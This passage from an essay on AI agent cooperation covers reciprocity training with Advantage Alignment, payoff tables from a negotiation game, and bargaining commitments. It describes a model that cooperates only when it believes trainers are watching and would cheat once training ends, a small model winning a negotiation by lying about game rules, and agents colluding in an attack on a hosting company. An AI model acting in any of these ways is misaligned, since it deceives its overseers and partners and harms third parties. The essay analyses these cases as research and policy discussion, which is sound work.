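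Agents trained with reinforcement learning often pursue unintended goals in situations outside their training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features play a large part in this problem. An agent rewarded for keeping agreements in a game about crates might therefore learn a goal involving crates instead of learning to keep agreements.

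*MoralReason* (2025) criticises Tennant and colleagues on similar grounds, arguing that the test games were too much like the training game to prove that the moral lesson had generalised. *Pedagogical Games* uses a harder test. A model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games and the difficulty suited the model. Training on two-player games did not have this effect, which suggests that a prisoner's dilemma may not teach general decency.

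Piche and colleagues set out to train reciprocity instead of generosity. They used a method called Advantage Alignment, in which an action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out for someone than they could otherwise have expected. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a high advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment reinforces them in proportion to

own advantage now + w × own recent advantages × partner's advantage now,

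where w is a weight that the experimenters choose. Suppose an action costs the agent 1 and benefits its partner by 3, and w is 0.5. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the sum is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training makes the action more likely. If they add up to −2, the sum is −4, and training makes it less likely. The agent learns to help partners when things have been going well for it and to stop when they have not.

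They tested the method on the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in three games. In one, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins each round. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines which player values each coin at 10 points and which at 1. If both tell the truth and the coins go to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both claim everything, each averages 27.5. The table shows what three kinds of trained agent earned.

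| Average points earned by | Against the cooperative agent | Against the greedy agent | Against the reciprocal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent (trained on the sum of both rewards) | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Greedy agent (trained on its own reward) | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal agent (Advantage Alignment) | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

An agent does best by being greedy against greedy or unconditionally cooperative agents, but by reciprocating against reciprocal ones. If a market contained only greedy and reciprocal agents, the reciprocal ones would earn more once they made up about a tenth of it. This weakens the argument that competition must favour agents that exploit the well-behaved. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to earn as much as it could from a fixed reciprocal one, it learned to cooperate, because the reciprocal agent's training had given the new agent an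 incentive to do so.

The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a model from another family, Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. The reciprocal agent also took some advantage of the cooperative one, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator did. It would be a safe partner for Ines but might take advantage of someone who never retaliated.

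### Commitment or stored incentive

A sceptic could say that these agents are no different from Ines. On this view, they cooperate because training rewarded them for cooperating, and it has merely made the incentive internal.

But rewards stop shaping the reciprocal agent's conduct when training ends, and in use it never sees its partner's rewards. If such an agent still cooperates when cheating would earn it more, it is incentive-robust over that range, whatever made it so. The sceptic's description is true of the agent's past, just as Binmore's account of the Orma villagers may be true of theirs.

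What an agent learned from its rewards matters more than the fact that it was rewarded. Suppose two models receive identical scores in training. The first has learned to keep agreements with partners who keep theirs. The second has learned to do whatever its trainers reward, and it cooperates because it thinks they may be watching. The second is like Ines, and it will cheat once it is confident that training is over. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* distinguishes between agents that follow norms strategically, to avoid the consequences of breaking them, and agents that follow them without such calculation. Training scores can't separate the two, so telling them apart requires observing the models where good conduct would go unrewarded.

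Parents face the same difficulty. A girl may first return lost money because her parents praise her for it. If she returns a wallet thirty years later when nobody could find out, we don't say she is still working for praise. Aristotle thought people become just by doing just acts, long before they understand why the acts are just. But another child with the same upbringing may learn only to avoid being caught, and both will behave well when their parents are watching.

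The comparison with a child fails in two ways. Praise works on a child because she wants it, whereas a training reward can change a model's conduct without the model wanting anything. Her parents also give her reasons, which she can question and eventually accept as her own or reject. A Kantian would say that she acquires a commitment only then, when she returns the wallet because it belongs to someone. Learning from examples instead of rewards has the same problem. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated what a self-interested agent and a morally motivated one would do in a prisoner's dilemma played in turns, and trained GPT-4o to give those answers. A model can copy the right answers without understanding why they are right. Anthropic explains its reasons at length in its constitution, hoping that Claude will agree with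 them, but a model trained on an explanation may likewise learn only to repeat it.

If Ruth's partner only wants crates, he may care little whether the agent has a friend's reasons for honouring agreements. A permanent disposition to honour them would give him most of the security that Pettit describes, even if he doubted that the agent had those reasons.

He should worry more about how permanent the disposition is. A developer can retrain a model at any time, which parents can't do to a grown woman. Tennant and colleagues trained selfishness out of a model, while the ordinary training that Piche and colleagues used removed other models' initial cooperation. So a model's commitment can withstand incentives to defect and still depend on its developer's incentives. Affonso's figures for successive generations are what we would expect if developers gave little attention to cooperation, though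 the figures don't show why the rates changed.

### When steadfast agents do harm

Agents can also be too steadfast in cooperating. The cooperative agents that Piche and colleagues trained earned far less against greedy agents than greedy agents earned against each other. The prosocial agents in Huang and colleagues' model have the same weakness, as Ruth would if she valued her partner's points as much as her own. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one selfish agent can bring down a group of prosocial ones.

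A robustly cooperative agent also has to be reliably hard to fool, and being capable does not guarantee that. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to play Trust-and-Split, a game in which the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand values the coins more. Its opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and therefore that it valued the coins more, and the larger model conceded.

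Commitments can also clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, imagines two systems that each, without seeing what the other has done, bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. Neither successor can back down, so they fight. Each system could instead have promised to lower its demand if the two demands were incompatible, but then the other would gain by demanding more. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs have the same flaw.

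As a remedy, the Center proposes a "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two agents could keep their incompatible demands but agree in advance not to use their most destructive weapons if they fight. They would not first have to agree on what division is fair.

Making conflict less destructive may encourage bigger demands, however. Suppose two agents are dividing a resource worth 10 points, and each can either demand 6 or settle for a certain 4. If both demand 6, they fight and each ends up with 1. An agent then does better by demanding 6 if it thinks the other is less than 40 per cent likely to do the same. If an agreement to limit the fighting raises the payoff from conflict to 3, that threshold rises to about 67 per cent. The Center therefore expects agents to accept such agreements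 only with partners whose demands don't rise in response. It also warns that a well-meant rule could prevent agents from making conflict less destructive. For example, a developer might forbid its AI ever to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't make a change that would limit the damage from a conflict if no human was available to approve it.

Agents may also keep commitments to the wrong partners. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent in such a group would have been right to let the others down. Incentives don't prevent this problem, because a mechanism that helps traders keep a bargain can also help them fix prices. Tewolde accepts this and wants evaluations to cover who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not aid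 or collude with other AI systems, including copies of itself, in unsafe conduct. A developer who wants agents like Ruth rather than Victor has to train them to refuse some agreements as well as to keep the rest.

### Designs that combine the two

AI agents can be governed by both incentives and dispositions. Huang and colleagues found that contracts and prosociality were substitutes when a contract could cover everything that mattered, and complements when it couldn't. A marketplace could therefore use contracts for what it can observe, such as whether a crate arrives undamaged, and rely on the agents' dispositions for what it can't, such as how the crate was packed. Tewolde suspects that agents did well under contracts partly because the new incentives are explicit in a contract, whereas agents have to infer them from a record of past dealings. He proposes that designers publish a "mechanism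 card" for each system of rules, listing its requirements, guarantees, test results and known failures. The card could also list the conduct that the rules can't govern, so that users know where they depend on the agents' dispositions.

Even a modest commitment makes enforcement easier. Suppose an agent gains 1.5 points by cheating but counts breaking an agreement as a loss of 1 point. A court then only has to outweigh the remaining 0.5 points. If the court catches one cheat in twenty, the fine needed to deter the agent falls from 30 points to 10. The fine also offers some protection when training has failed, as it did in two of the eight runs of Advantage Alignment.

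Participants in a marketplace would still want to know which agents have the disposition. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could check one another's code for it before dealing, an idea close to program equilibrium. Checking a prompt may be feasible, but nobody can yet reliably read a disposition from billions of weights, so certification would have to rest largely on tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends testing separate properties rather than staging more prisoner's dilemmas. To assess trustworthiness, for example, testers would check whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, and whether it avoids making commitments it may be unable to keep. Narrow tests can take many forms and are harder for a model to recognise. The Foundation cautions that current models' inclinations come mostly from training for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they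 may be a poor guide to future agents trained for other purposes.

Some agents may not need the training. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma played between teams, a single trained agent could spread cooperative behaviour to untrained ones just by talking to them. This would help a marketplace that can't choose its participants. But agents that pick up cooperation this easily might also pick up worse behaviour the same way.

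Penalties could also weaken the dispositions they are supposed to support, as the fines in Haifa may have done. The experiments by Huang and colleagues give a first hint about whether this happens in models. In their prisoner's dilemma, enforcing the contract helped selfish agents and made almost no difference to agents with no instruction either way. In a stag hunt, a kind of assurance game, enforcement raised the score of selfish agents from 16.7 to 32.1 but lowered that of uninstructed agents from 94.4 to 82.4. The uninstructed agents may have treated whatever the program didn't punish as permitted, or they may have written worse contracts when they knew that a program would enforce them. Before introducing any fines, a marketplace could test these explanations by giving agents the same contract with and without enforcement.
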